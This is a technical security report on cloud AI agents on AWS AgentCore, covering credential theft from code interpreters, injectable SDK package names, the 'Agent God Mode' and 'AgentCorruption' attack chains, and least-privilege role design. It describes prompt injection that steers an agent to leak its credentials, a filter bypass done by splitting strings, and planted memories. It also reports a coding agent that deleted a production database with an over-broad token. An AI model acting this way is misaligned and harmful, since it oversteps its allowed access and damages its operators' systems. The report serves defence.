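AWS's default code interpreter has no credentials. A customer can also create a custom one with an execution role, for instance to let the code read files from storage. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* points out that anyone who can invoke such an interpreter gains the use of a second role. The caller can run any code in the interpreter, and that code runs under the interpreter's role.

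The role's trust policy doesn't prevent this, because it only controls who may assume the role. The caller only sends code to an interpreter that already has the role, and never assumes it directly.

Suppose the support assistant's developers want it to add up invoice figures, so they give it a tool for running code and permission to invoke any interpreter in the account. The data team has an interpreter whose role can read the sales database. An attacker who plants a paragraph that gets the assistant to choose that interpreter can reach the database, even though the assistant's own role can't. The refund function in the previous section was a second deputy of the same kind, but it could only do one job, while an interpreter can do anything its role permits.

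Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes how the company's researcher obtained a role's credentials from an interpreter in sandbox mode, which AWS had described as having no external network access. He found that the code could still reach S3, though not most other AWS services. He reasoned that the role's credentials must therefore be inside the sandbox, and he looked for them in the metadata service. AWS had a filter that rejected code containing either of two strings from the service's address, but he easily avoided it by splitting the strings up. With the credentials on his own machine, he could make calls that had failed inside the sandbox, because the network restrictions applied to the sandboxed code and not to the role.

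He didn't need an internet connection to get the credentials out, because an interpreter returns its output to the caller. (Data could also leave through DNS, the system that looks up site names, until AWS closed that route, according to BeyondTrust (2026).)

AWS told Sonrai that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for giving their interpreters suitable roles. But it did publish the guidance on credentials quoted above, which says that an execution role should have no more privileges than the users who can invoke the resource. If a company follows this rule, a caller gains no extra privileges by using the interpreter's role.

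The rule helps less when an agent reads strangers' documents. The agent invokes the interpreter under its own role, so if that role is broad, the interpreter's role can also be broad without breaking the rule. Yet the person who planted text in a document may have no rights in the account at all.

### Four ways to the same credentials

BeyondTrust, a security company that sells identity and access products, found that the same method works throughout AgentCore. Four kinds of resource run on the same kind of small virtual machine and get credentials from the same service. Anyone who can run code or control a browser in one of these resources can take the credentials for its role.

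| Resource | Permission the attacker starts with | Role reached | Can it run without a role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime, which hosts a customer's own agent | `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` | The agent's execution role | No |
| Harness, AWS's ready-made agent program | `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` | The harness's execution role | No |
| Custom code interpreter | `StartCodeInterpreterSession` and `InvokeCodeInterpreter` | The interpreter's execution role | Yes |
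| Custom browser | `StartBrowserSession` and `ConnectBrowserAutomationStream` | The browser's execution role | Yes |

In the first two cases, one permission lets the caller run commands with full control of the virtual machine where the agent runs. The model never receives the request, so its instructions and content filters don't apply. AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes this permission. A runtime rejects the call if it identifies callers by web tokens instead of IAM.

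An attacker who finds no useful role on an existing resource may be able to create a resource with a better one. This requires several creation permissions and `iam:PassRole`, which lets them hand a role to a service. They can then choose any role that they are allowed to pass and that AgentCore can assume. BeyondTrust believes that most accidental escalation paths come from `iam:PassRole` permissions that are broader than the deployment requires.

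All of these paths start from an identity in the account, such as an employee's or one that an intruder has stolen. The customer with the doctored invoice has no such identity, so he can take one of these paths only if the assistant's role includes the starting permission and the assistant has a tool that uses that permission. BeyondTrust's map therefore mostly shows how an intruder with a weak role can obtain a stronger one.

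AWS again recommends restricting permissions. *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* says that not everyone who can invoke an agent should be able to run commands on its machine. Sonrai had complained that AgentCore did not support resource policies, but AWS now describes them for runtimes and their endpoints. For interpreters and browsers, BeyondTrust has the simpler recommendation of creating them without a role if the code inside doesn't need AWS, so that there are no credentials to steal.

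### A package name that became a command

In 2026 AWS disclosed two flaws through which a much smaller input could reach an interpreter's credentials. Both were in AgentCore's Python software development kit (SDK), the library developers use to build agents on the service. The SDK's `install_packages()` function, which adds software packages to a code interpreter session, put each package's name into a command and sent it to the interpreter's shell to run. An agent might take the name from its model, which might have taken it from a document.

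Sergio Garcia, a researcher at BeyondTrust, found both flaws. According to *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026), the SDK rejected package names that contained any of five characters with a special meaning in a shell, but it allowed line breaks, which end one command and begin another. Whatever followed a line break in the name therefore ran as a command. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) emphasises a different consequence of the same weak check, which is that a crafted name could make the installer fetch packages from a stranger's server or expose files in the sandbox.

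A list of forbidden characters blocks only what someone thought to include. Hardy saw the same weakness in making the compiler refuse to write to BILL. In its first fix, AWS replaced the list with a pattern that valid names had to match. But the pattern accepted almost anything inside square brackets, which are meant for a package's optional extras, and Garcia put a command there. In the second fix, AWS tightened the pattern and quoted each name so that the shell reads it only as text.

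| Flaw | Affected SDK versions | What the check missed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12530 | 1.1.3 to 1.6.0 | Line breaks and installer options | 1.6.1 |
| CVE-2026-16796 | All before 1.18.1, according to AWS; 1.6.1 to 1.18.0, according to Smith | Commands inside square brackets | 1.18.1 |

Quoting protects a shell from injected commands in roughly the way a parameterised query protects a database, so the SDK's part of the problem had an ordinary fix. The fix does not stop planted text from influencing which package the model requests. For customers who cannot upgrade, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises against passing "untrusted or model-generated input" to the function, which groups the model's output with untrusted input.

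Both flaws scored 7.3 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 8.4 on version 4.0. According to their records, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2395* (2026) and *PYSEC-2026-3551* (2026), the version 4.0 score is based on a high impact on the confidentiality and integrity of the vulnerable system and no impact on any other system. That fits an interpreter without a role. If the interpreter's role can read every secret in the account, the damage extends well beyond the sandbox, but the score stays the same.

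According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), the theft worked only if the attacker could influence a name that reached the function, the SDK was a vulnerable version, and the interpreter was a custom one with a role attached. The isolation between virtual machines held throughout. Garcia told Smith that he "just needed a package name the validation would accept".

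How much risk the flaws added depends on the agent. If its model could already send any code to the interpreter, an attacker who controlled the model's output could read the credentials without exploiting the flaws. The flaws mattered more where developers had written the code themselves and let only the package names vary, because those developers had reason to think no outsider could run code there.

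### What limits stolen credentials

Temporary credentials expire, usually within hours, but a script can copy 120 secrets in far less time, and a stolen database password keeps working after the credentials used to fetch it expire. The thief can also keep getting new credentials from the metadata service for as long as his way in remains open.

A company can stop stolen credentials from working outside its own cloud network by adding a network condition to its policies, which makes AWS refuse the role's requests from anywhere else. The agent then has to run in that network, and the company can enforce this with other AWS policy conditions that reject any runtime outside approved networks. Some AWS services make further requests on a role's behalf from their own addresses, so the policy also needs exceptions, each narrow enough that someone with stolen credentials can't use it.

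A network condition does not stop an attacker who can keep running commands on the agent's machine, because he can make his calls from inside the approved network. He never needs to take the credentials off the machine, but he is still limited by what the machine can reach and by the role's permissions.

Revocation depends on someone noticing the theft. By default, CloudTrail records the creation of AgentCore resources but not the calls that run code in them. Customers can pay to log those calls, but the records show who made each call, not the code it contained. AWS automatically keeps a separate log of the commands people run on a runtime or harness. Customers have to set up such a log themselves for an interpreter, and BeyondTrust found no log of what happens inside a browser session.

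When an attacker uses the stolen credentials outside the interpreter, CloudTrail records the management actions under the interpreter's identity. Sonrai warns that these actions may blend in with the interpreter's normal activity, especially if it normally reads and writes files. An unfamiliar network address can reveal the theft if someone checks for it.

An administrator who notices the theft can't cancel the stolen credentials, but can add a policy to the role that denies every request from sessions that began before a given moment. This also cuts off the agent's legitimate sessions until they get new credentials, and the thief can get new ones too if the original vulnerability is still open. If the thief has already used the stolen credentials to assume another role, the policy doesn't end that second session, and the administrator has to find and revoke it separately.

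## What have broad roles allowed on real cloud platforms?

Someone who steals a role's credentials can do whatever the role allows, so the damage depends on the role's permissions. A developer in a hurry may let a setup tool choose those permissions. In late 2025, two groups of researchers reported to AWS that, under the default roles for agents on AgentCore, an attacker who controlled one agent could reach the others in the same account.

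### Agent God Mode

AWS offers a command-line starter toolkit that deploys an agent to AgentCore. One command creates a runtime to host the agent, a memory store for its conversations, a repository for its container image (the packaged copy of its code and files) and an execution role. Unit 42 examined that role in a second article by Ori Hadad, published on 8 April 2026 according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*.

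The toolkit had just created one memory and one repository for the agent, but the role had wildcards in place of their names, so each permission covered every resource of that kind in the account. Unit 42 calls this "Agent God Mode".

| Permission, with a wildcard for the resource | Ordinary use | What an attacker with the role can do |
|---|---|---|
| `ecr:BatchGetImage` | Fetching the agent's own image | Download the code and files of any agent, and of unrelated programs |
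| `bedrock-agentcore:GetMemory` and `RetrieveMemoryRecords` | Recalling earlier conversations | Read any agent's conversations |
| `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeCodeInterpreter` | Running code for a task | Run code under any custom interpreter's role |
| `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntime` | Passing work to another agent | Set any other agent to work |

The memory permission alone was not quite enough to read a memory, because a program must also supply the memory's identifier. In Unit 42's test, the identifier was the agent's name and a string of ten letters. If each letter can be upper or lower case, there are 52¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, possible strings, far too many to guess.

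Unit 42 used one agent's role to download another agent's image and found the identifier in a configuration file inside it. With the identifier and the memory permission, an attacker can copy the second agent's conversation history.

The identifier worked as a password, since anyone with a toolkit role who knew it could open the memory, but every toolkit role could also download the file that contained it. Someone who reviewed only the memory permission might have thought the long identifiers made it safe enough, and someone who reviewed only the image permission might have worried only about source code. Hardy's colleagues at Tymshare made a similar mistake when they gave the compiler a licence for a whole directory so that it could write one file.

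The role also let an agent write to any other agent's memory. Agents read their memory in later sessions, so an attacker can use one agent to plant instructions for another, even one that never reads documents from outsiders.

Suppose the company with the support assistant adds a personnel agent that answers employees' questions about pay and sick leave. Both agents run in the same account under toolkit roles. The personnel agent talks only to employees and reads only internal files. A customer who has stolen the support assistant's credentials can still download the personnel agent's image, find the memory identifier in it and read what employees have asked. The customer can then add false information to the memory, such as a new address for sending medical certificates, which the agent may then repeat to employees.

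The permissions over interpreters and runtimes give the attacker more deputies. Interpreters and other agents run code under their own roles, so an agent with a trivial job can act through one with much greater rights, as the support assistant could act through the refund function. Unit 42 demonstrated the attacks on images and memory. Mitigant, which sells attack simulations, reports in *AgentCore or AgentSore* that its researchers later carried out all four attacks as one repeatable chain.

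A separate identity for each agent would not have prevented any of this, because the toolkit already created a role for each agent it deployed, and those roles were equally powerful. The same limit applies to IAM for Agents, which AWS announced at its re:Invent conference in 2026. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026), it gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. That should help an investigator work out which agent did what, but the damage an agent can do still depends on its permissions.

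Unit 42 reported the role to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS asked for more details in December and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. It told Unit 42 that roles from the toolkit's automatic setup "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the documentation that these roles are for development and testing.

Unit 42's attack chain begins with an agent the attacker already controls. Zenity Labs showed that a chat message could be enough to gain that control.

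### AgentCorruption

Zenity Labs published its findings as a series called AgentCorruption on 8 October 2026, to coincide with a talk at the SecTor conference in Toronto, according to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026). The target was an agent that the public could chat with. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) adds that the agent was built with Strands, an open-source agent framework, and had the framework's web tool.

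The chain ran as follows:

1. **Credentials.** A single message got the model to point its web tool at the metadata service, which returned the role's temporary credentials. The service answers programs on the machine without consulting IAM, so this took no permission at all.
2. **Discovery.** Outside the agent, the researchers used the credentials to list the other agents in the same account and region. This used the role's permission to list them.
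3. **Source code.** They downloaded the other agents' images with the role's permission to read from the image repositories.
4. **Invocation.** The permission to invoke any runtime let them call the other agents directly.
5. **Conversations.** The role's memory permissions let them read and delete private conversations and tamper with chat histories.
6. **Planted memories.** Write access to long-term memory let them change what an agent would recall later, so that their influence lasted beyond the session.

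*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the keys customers had stored for their agents were also accessible. A stored key may grant access to a service outside AWS.

The researchers had to steer a model only once, to get the credentials, and could do the rest with ordinary requests to AWS. Cornelißen similarly argues that only the first step was new and that cloud teams have known the rest of the pattern for years.

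The opening message also came from the person chatting with the agent rather than from a document planted for somebody else's session, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions in documents would never have examined it. The message is more like the clerk's request for the payroll file than the customer's doctored invoice.

AWS checked the requests against the role's policies, which allowed them, and the reported access stopped at the boundary of the account and region. The failure was a lack of separation between agents inside that boundary, which the default role had never provided. The claim in the title of Zenity's main article that the prompt "collapsed the entire cloud security model" is therefore too strong.

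Together, the two disclosures ran from November 2025 to October 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the toolkit's role to AWS |
| December 2025 | Zenity reports its chain to AWS |
| 28 January 2026 | AWS sends Unit 42 its clarifications |
| By February 2026 | AWS makes new agents use the metadata service that requires a token |
| 8 April 2026 | Unit 42 publishes Agent God Mode |
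| Between June and the end of September 2026 | AWS narrows the default role, according to Zenity |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes AgentCorruption |

Nobody outside AWS seems to know exactly when the role changed. Cornelißen gives the range in the table, while SC Media reports that the excessive permissions lasted until at least September. By either account, AWS made the credentials harder to steal months before it reduced what a thief could do with them.

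That order left customers exposed if attackers found another way in, and other ways existed. Until 31 July, for example, a flaw in AWS's harness let some callers use an agent's tools without going through the model. Anyone who obtained a default role's credentials by a different route could have repeated the rest of Zenity's chain.

A narrower default also doesn't by itself change existing roles. A customer who deployed an agent before the change needs to check the policy in their account for any of the old wildcards.

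### Who should answer for a default?

Cornelißen reports that AWS does not consider AgentCorruption a vulnerability. AWS took the same position with Sonrai on code interpreters, saying that code on the machine is expected to have access to the role's credentials and that the customer must choose a suitable role. In its documentation on agents, AWS likewise tells customers to start with no permissions and add only what each task requires.

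The researchers blame the default settings. Unit 42 writes that the toolkit was designed more for easy deployment than for least privilege. AppSec Labs, a security consultancy, is scathing about the response to Unit 42: "That is the fix. Documentation." It says it constantly finds such defaults at its clients because their tools come with them, not because the clients are foolish.

AWS responded differently to a programming error in the same toolkit. Versions before 0.1.13 did not check who owned a storage bucket, so a stranger could inject code while the toolkit was building an agent. AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026) gives the flaw a public vulnerability number and names the fixed version. For the broad role, AWS added a warning to the documentation and, months later, narrowed the default.

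The difference makes sense if a vulnerability is software that does something its makers did not intend, because the toolkit's makers intended it to grant those permissions. But the two problems make each other worse, because code injected during the build would run in AgentCore under the agent's role. If the toolkit had also created that role, the stranger would have had access to the account's other agents. A severity score for the programming error alone reflects little of this added risk.

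AWS has a strong case about the credentials. A program needs them to use its role, and the token requirement can make it harder, but not impossible, for an outsider to get them through a carelessly written tool. A customer also knows an agent's purpose better than AWS does.

AWS's defence of its newer role manager, that it can't predict which services a customer's code will call, is weaker for the toolkit's role. The toolkit had created the agent's memory and image repository itself, so it could have listed them by name in the policy. It couldn't predict which interpreters or other agents the customer might want, but it could have left out those permissions until the customer asked for them. AWS later narrowed the default, which suggests that a tighter role was practical from the start.

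A broad role has some merit in a toolkit for beginners, because a developer whose first agent fails with an access error may respond by granting it every permission. But a role that is too broad causes no errors in testing or production, so nothing prompts the developer to go back to the warning they read on the first day.

AWS has since described its responsibility more broadly. In his re:Invent keynote, chief executive Matt Garman said AWS was responsible for helping companies "understand and control" the problems that hold back their use of agents, including security, ITPro reports. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout says that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent runtime and the security controls, customers still need ways to test whether the controls work as intended.

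### Google's agents, and tool calls without a model

In 2025, Tenable, another security company, found a similar problem on Google Cloud, where text in a log could steer Google's cloud assistant. Logs often record parts of the requests that strangers send to a public website, so a stranger may be able to write text into a log without an account. If an administrator then asks an assistant to explain the log, the stranger's text becomes part of the model's input.

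Other flaws let attackers trigger tools without persuading a model. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, the founders of Stealth, presented a group of these flaws as CoreBreak at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. In each case, according to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026), the vulnerable code ran anything that had the form of a tool call without checking that the model had produced it.

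On AWS, the flaw was in the service that runs AgentCore's ready-made harness. An authenticated caller could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the harness would run the named tool without calling the model. AWS says the flaw affected the service before 31 July 2026. The service now rejects tool calls from the caller, and customers did not have to do anything to get the fix.

A similar shortcut remained in Strands, which the researchers say the harness is built on. If the latest message in a conversation contains a tool call, the code runs the tool without calling the model. Somebody proposed a change to remove the shortcut in April 2026, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. The Hacker News found the shortcut still in place on 5 August. The shortcut is dangerous only if an application lets untrusted people submit structured messages or alter the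 stored conversation.

Google's flaw was in its Agent Development Kit, a library for building agents. To exploit it, an attacker had to control the events recorded in a session or be able to submit function calls as a user. Google fixed the flaw in version 2.5.0. The flaw at Vercel, a web hosting company, affected packages for running two programming agents. To exploit it, an attacker had to already have code running inside the agent's sandbox.

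These cases are closer to Hardy's compiler than to a model that misreads an invoice. The program accepts a name from someone without authority and always uses its own authority to act on what is named. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not help, because the model plays no part in the decision.

| Case | What the attacker needs first | Must a model be steered? |
|---|---|---|
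| AgentCorruption | A chat with a public agent | Yes, once |
| Google's cloud assistant | A way to put text in a log | Yes |
| Agent God Mode | Control of one agent | No |
| Custom code interpreters on AgentCore | Permission to invoke one | No |
| AgentCore harness | Authenticated access to the harness | No |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | Control of session events or submitted function calls | No |
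| Vercel's packages | Code running in the sandbox | No |

The interpreter case comes from Sonrai Security. An attacker could still get one of the starting points in the lower rows by steering a model, but also by using a stolen employee account or an ordinary software flaw.

Permissions matter in every row. According to The Hacker News, an attacker who exploits the CoreBreak flaws gains nothing from an agent with no sensitive tools. A narrow role similarly limits what an attack can do, whether or not a model is involved, whereas an injection filter can help only when one is.

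### Outside the laboratory

All the results above come from systems that researchers set up or chose to test. Real incidents have been messier, and the best-known ones only partly fit the pattern.

In July 2025 an outsider planted a prompt in the extension for Amazon Q, AWS's programming assistant. Zenity Labs traces the incident to an unauthorised change to the extension's code on GitHub, together with mistakes in automation. A prompt planted this way is more serious than one in a doctored invoice, because it comes with the software and can reach everyone who installs the extension, not just one company's assistant. Such an assistant may also be able to use any cloud credentials stored on a programmer's computer.

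In April 2026, a programming agent in the Cursor editor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds, according to an analysis by NHI Mgmt Group that draws on a blog post by the security company Zenity. No attacker was involved. The agent was trying to fix a problem when it found an API token, a key that lets a program use an online service. The token permitted much more than the task needed, and the agent used it to delete the database.

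This was the kind of accident that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind when they argued for least privilege, not a case of a confused deputy, because no outsider directed the agent. A token without permission to delete the database would have stopped the agent regardless of why it went wrong. Zenity concludes from this and similar incidents that a developer's instructions to a model are only advice. It says several users on Cursor's forum have reported destructive operations that violated explicit instructions. Zenity sells controls for agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the NCSC's account of how models treat instructions also supports it.

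Amazon reported a campaign that began on 3 October 2026, in which criminals used AI agents to find exposed AI applications and steal the API keys stored in them. The agents ran on Artex, an open-source security testing tool. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents tested the keys and pooled the working ones to pay for the language models that powered further thefts. Amazon discovered the campaign because the agents sent records of their work to Amazon's decoy servers.

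The agents mostly exploited common weaknesses. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* lists default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed configuration files and known software flaws. Some agents also tried to reach cloud metadata services through forged requests, the technique used in the first step of AgentCorruption. The records include hundreds of targets, but Amazon could not verify every outcome and warns that not all of them were breached.

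The operators of one campaign told their agents to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. Credentials for a narrow role are less useful to such attackers, even if they are just as easy to steal.

Cloudflare separately investigated incidents linked to Artex. In one, Columbus Post reports, attackers had obtained a token that covered a whole account and could be used from any address, at any rate. Investigators counted about 400 requests to export databases within an hour. Cloudflare has not confirmed whether those requests succeeded.

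None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a stranger's document causing a hosted agent to misuse its cloud role, so they are little help in estimating how often this happens. A victim could also miss such an attack, because it would look like the agent's normal work in AWS's logs. Somebody would have to compare the agent's requests with the documents it was reading when it made them to recognise the attack.

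## How is a least-privilege role for an agent built, and what does it stop?

The support assistant's role covers every bucket, secret and function in the account, 220 resources in all. The assistant needs only four of them: the upload bucket, the summary bucket, the key to the ticketing system and the function that files tickets.

A developer can read an ordinary program's source code, list the calls it makes and allow only those. An agent's code shows which tools the model can choose, but not which it will choose or what it will use them on. In a security blog post about agents, AWS therefore tells customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it has. The agent might misuse a permission because of planted text, a misread request, faulty reasoning or a tool that someone has tampered with. AWS suggests judging each permission by the damage the agent could do with it outside its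 intended job.

### From 220 resources to four

The policy that the developers wrote in a hurry looks like this. (It leaves out what any agent needs in order to run, such as permission to write logs and call the model, and so does the later version.)

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:*", "secretsmanager:GetSecretValue",
                 "lambda:InvokeFunction"],
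      "Resource": "*" }
  ]
}
```

An administrator starts by naming the actions. The job requires only two storage actions, reading a file and writing one, so those replace `s3:*`. The assistant can no longer list or delete files, but it can still read or overwrite any file whose name it has, in any of the 40 buckets. The administrator then names a resource for each action and adds a condition:

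```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-uploads/*" },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-summaries/*" },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "secretsmanager:GetSecretValue",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:secretsmanager:eu-west-1:111122223333:secret:ticketing-key-AbCdEf" },
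    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "lambda:InvokeFunction",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:eu-west-1:111122223333:function:file-ticket" },
    { "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["s3:*", "secretsmanager:*", "lambda:*"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": { "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0a1b2c3d" } } }
  ]
}
```

The last statement uses a network condition to guard against stolen credentials. It denies calls to storage, secrets and functions unless they come through the company's private AWS network (`vpc-0a1b2c3d`), so the assistant has to reach these three services over private connections. The condition doesn't reduce the number of resources the role can access.

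| Version of the role | Buckets | Secrets | Functions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 120 | 60 | 220 |
| Named actions, any resource | 40 | 120 | 60 | 220 |
| Named actions and resources | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ticketing key moved to the function's role | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The three attacks that the doctored invoice made possible now fail. AWS denies requests to read the billing database's password, replace the payment page or run the refund function, because no policy statement allows them. The clerk who asks for the payroll file doesn't get it either. These denials don't depend on how well the model resists injection, so repeated attempts fail too.

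### Moving the key into the ticket function

The last row of the table requires one more change. Until now the assistant has fetched the ticketing key and passed it to the function, so the key has been in the model's working text, where planted text could make the model copy it into a summary. The administrator can move the permission to read the key from the assistant's role to the function's own role. The function then fetches the key whenever it runs, so the model never sees the key, and someone who steals the assistant's credentials can't use them to read it.

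This makes the function a deputy, like the refund function. It uses a key that the assistant lacks to act on text the model wrote, perhaps under a customer's influence. The possible harm depends on what the function accepts. If it accepts only a title, a description and a team from a fixed list, the customer can get misleading tickets filed. If it forwards any request to the ticketing system, the customer may be able to read or close other people's tickets, and hiding the key from the assistant gives little protection.

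### One role per tool, or one session per task

The administrator can also divide the role by tool, so that the reading tool can only read uploads, the writing tool can only write summaries, and the ticket tool can only invoke the function. An attacker who finds a flaw in the reading tool then can't use it to overwrite a summary. But planted text may get the model to call any of the tools, which lets the attacker use all three roles. Dividing the role also gives little protection against credential theft if the tools all run on the agent's machine, because the machine's own role must be able to assume the other three. The separation is stronger if each tool runs as its own function, with credentials that never reach the agent's machine.

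AWS recommends a different arrangement, with one role and a session policy for each tool. When the agent calls a tool, its code assumes the role and passes the session policy, and the resulting credentials allow only what both the role and the session policy allow. AWS's sample code passes a ready-made read-only policy and requests credentials that last an hour.

A session policy can also limit access to what a single task needs. The upload bucket counts as one resource but holds every customer's documents. When the clerk picks an invoice, ordinary code has the file's name before the model reads anything, so it can pass a session policy that allows only reading that file and writing one summary. The hidden paragraph then can't get the assistant to read another customer's contract. This works only if the code takes the file name from the clerk's choice. A name taken from the model's tool call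 could come from the hidden paragraph, and the session policy would then allow access to that file if the role does.

The program that assumes a role chooses whether to pass a session policy, and if it doesn't, AWS applies only the role's other limits. AgentCore's runtime settings don't let customers narrow the execution role for a single invocation, so the agent's own code has to assume a second role with a session policy. Someone who steals the execution role's credentials can assume the second role without that policy and get all of the second role's permissions.

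A separate program outside the agent's machine could request the credentials instead. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, proposes such a credential broker in an Internet-Draft, an early proposal for a technical standard. One part of the broker decides on requests but has no credentials, and another issues credentials only with signed approval from the first. Hartman's example is an agent that reads performance data from AWS, queries a database, files a ticket and messages the staff on call. Without a broker, the agent holds four long-lived credentials at once. The broker limits it to a credential for the current step, and the one for the performance data expires after 60 seconds.

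An attacker who takes over the agent during that step finds little to steal. But the agent can still request the next credential, and planted text can influence how the agent describes the task to the broker. Hartman has the broker compare each request with the agent's usual behaviour and has a person approve riskier operations. The broker can't easily catch a harmful request that looks like routine work.

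### The outer limits and how they combine

Someone will edit the assistant's role again, and a careless edit could undo these restrictions. AWS has other kinds of policy that cap what a role can do, even if the role's own policies allow more.

| Limit | Who usually sets it | What it covers | Can it grant access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission boundary | Security team | One role or user | No |
| Session policy | The program that assumes the role | One session | No |
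| Service control policy | The organisation's administrators | Every identity in an account or group of accounts | No |
| Resource control policy | The organisation's administrators | Resources in those accounts, whoever calls | No |
| Resource policy | The resource's owner | One resource, such as a bucket | Yes |

For a resource without a policy of its own, the rule is an intersection:

allowed = role's policies ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ service control policies ∩ resource control policies

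An action is allowed only if it is in every one of these sets, and an explicit deny in any of them overrides every allow. If the company has not set one of the limits, that limit drops out of the formula. AWS documents these rules in *Policy evaluation logic* and *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*. Suppose the assistant's boundary allows only storage and functions. If a colleague later gives the role permission to read every secret, the assistant still can't read any, because secrets are outside the boundary.

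According to AWS, the main use of permissions boundaries is to limit the permissions of roles that developers create. In the documentation's example, an administrator lets a colleague create users only if he attaches a particular boundary, and AWS refuses his request when he forgets. A company can apply the same rule to developers who create roles for agents. A setup tool that runs under a developer's credentials then has to attach the boundary too, or AWS won't create the role.

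The exceptions to the intersection rule come from resource policies, which can grant access themselves. Within one account, the effect depends on how the resource's policy identifies the caller. A role and a single session of that role have different ARNs, and AWS treats them differently. Suppose someone edits the policy on the billing password to let the assistant read it, though neither the assistant's role nor its boundary mentions secrets:

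| Who the secret's policy allows | Does the gap in the role's own policies stop the read? | Does the gap in the boundary stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The role | No | Yes |
| One session of the role | No | No |
| Everyone, on condition that the caller's `aws:PrincipalArn` is the role | No | No |

A gap in a session policy has the same effect as a gap in the boundary. Service control policies, resource control policies and explicit denies still apply in all three cases. So if the assistant must never read secrets except through its ticket function, the administrator should write an explicit deny instead of relying on the absence of an allow. A role's trust policy and an encryption key's policy are exceptions in the other direction, because each must itself allow access even if the caller's own policies already do.

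Sonrai Security's *AI in AWS* recommends backing up the agent's role with resource policies on storage and functions, in case the role is too broad. Those policies need to explicitly deny any access the agent shouldn't have, because within one account, leaving the agent out of a bucket's policy doesn't block access that its role already allows.

AWS also recommends a data perimeter, a combination of these policies that allows access only by trusted identities, to trusted resources, from expected networks. The network condition in the assistant's policy is one part of it. Another is a policy on the private connection between the company's network and a service such as S3. An attacker who can run code on the agent's machine might upload the company's data with credentials from his own AWS account, and the role's policies can't stop a request made under another identity. A policy on the connection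 can refuse requests from outside identities or to outside buckets. It only affects traffic that takes that connection, so the company also has to close the machine's other routes to the internet.

These limits assume that the agent can't obtain a different role. An agent that sets up cloud resources may be able to pass roles to services. If it can also create and invoke functions, it can use them to do anything those roles allow. An administrator can limit the `iam:PassRole` permission to one named role and one named service. The support assistant doesn't need this permission.

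### Telling an agent's calls from a person's

A programming assistant on a developer's computer often works under the developer's own role. The developer may need permission to delete files, but the company may not want the assistant to have that permission. Because they share a role, narrowing it would limit both the developer and the assistant.

AWS has added two condition keys for this problem, which apply to agents that connect through AWS's own Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a standard way of connecting agents to tools. According to AWS's post on the new keys, one of these servers can call over 15,000 AWS operations. When a request comes through one of the servers, AWS sets `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to true and puts the server's name in `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`. The caller can't forge either value. A company can then deny deletions that come through the servers and still let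 people delete files directly.

The keys replaced an older method in which using the tool server required its own permission. Some companies wrote policies that denied actions such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, but AWS warns in its troubleshooting advice that those statements no longer have any effect.

An agent that has a shell or can run code can also bypass the tool server and send the same deletion request directly to AWS under the developer's credentials. AWS doesn't set the keys on these direct requests. It acknowledges this and advises customers to rely on narrow roles and organisation-wide limits for that route, or to remove the general-purpose tools. Companies that run their own tool servers don't get the keys at all. They can have the server attach labels to its sessions, but they then have to trust its code to do so every time.

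Pico, in *AWS marked the agent traffic*, describes a further gap. Suppose a company denies deletions through AWS's tool servers but lets the agent invoke a clean-up function. The function runs under its own role, so when it deletes a file, its request carries neither key and the deny doesn't apply. Pico reports no test of this and promotes a service that tracks agents' behaviour, but the argument, which is based on how IAM works, fits the rules for functions described above. Pico suggests adding a matching deny to the function's role. That deny can't depend on the keys, so it would also stop the function from deleting files when a person invokes it.

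For the support assistant, the keys add little. No person works under its role, so the company can simply narrow the role.

### Which steps of a takeover the limits would have broken

Agent God Mode and AgentCorruption show how much these limits would have protected against an attacker who already controlled one agent. The table combines the steps of the two attacks. The middle column shows the result if the agent's role had allowed access only to the agent's own resources. The last column shows the result if the broad role had stayed in place under one permission boundary shared by every agent in the account.

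| Step | Role limited to the agent's own resources | One boundary shared by all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Take the role's credentials from the machine | Not broken | Not broken |
| Use them on an outside computer | Not broken | Not broken |
| List the other agents and their memories | Broken only if the role can't list log groups | Broken if it leaves that out |
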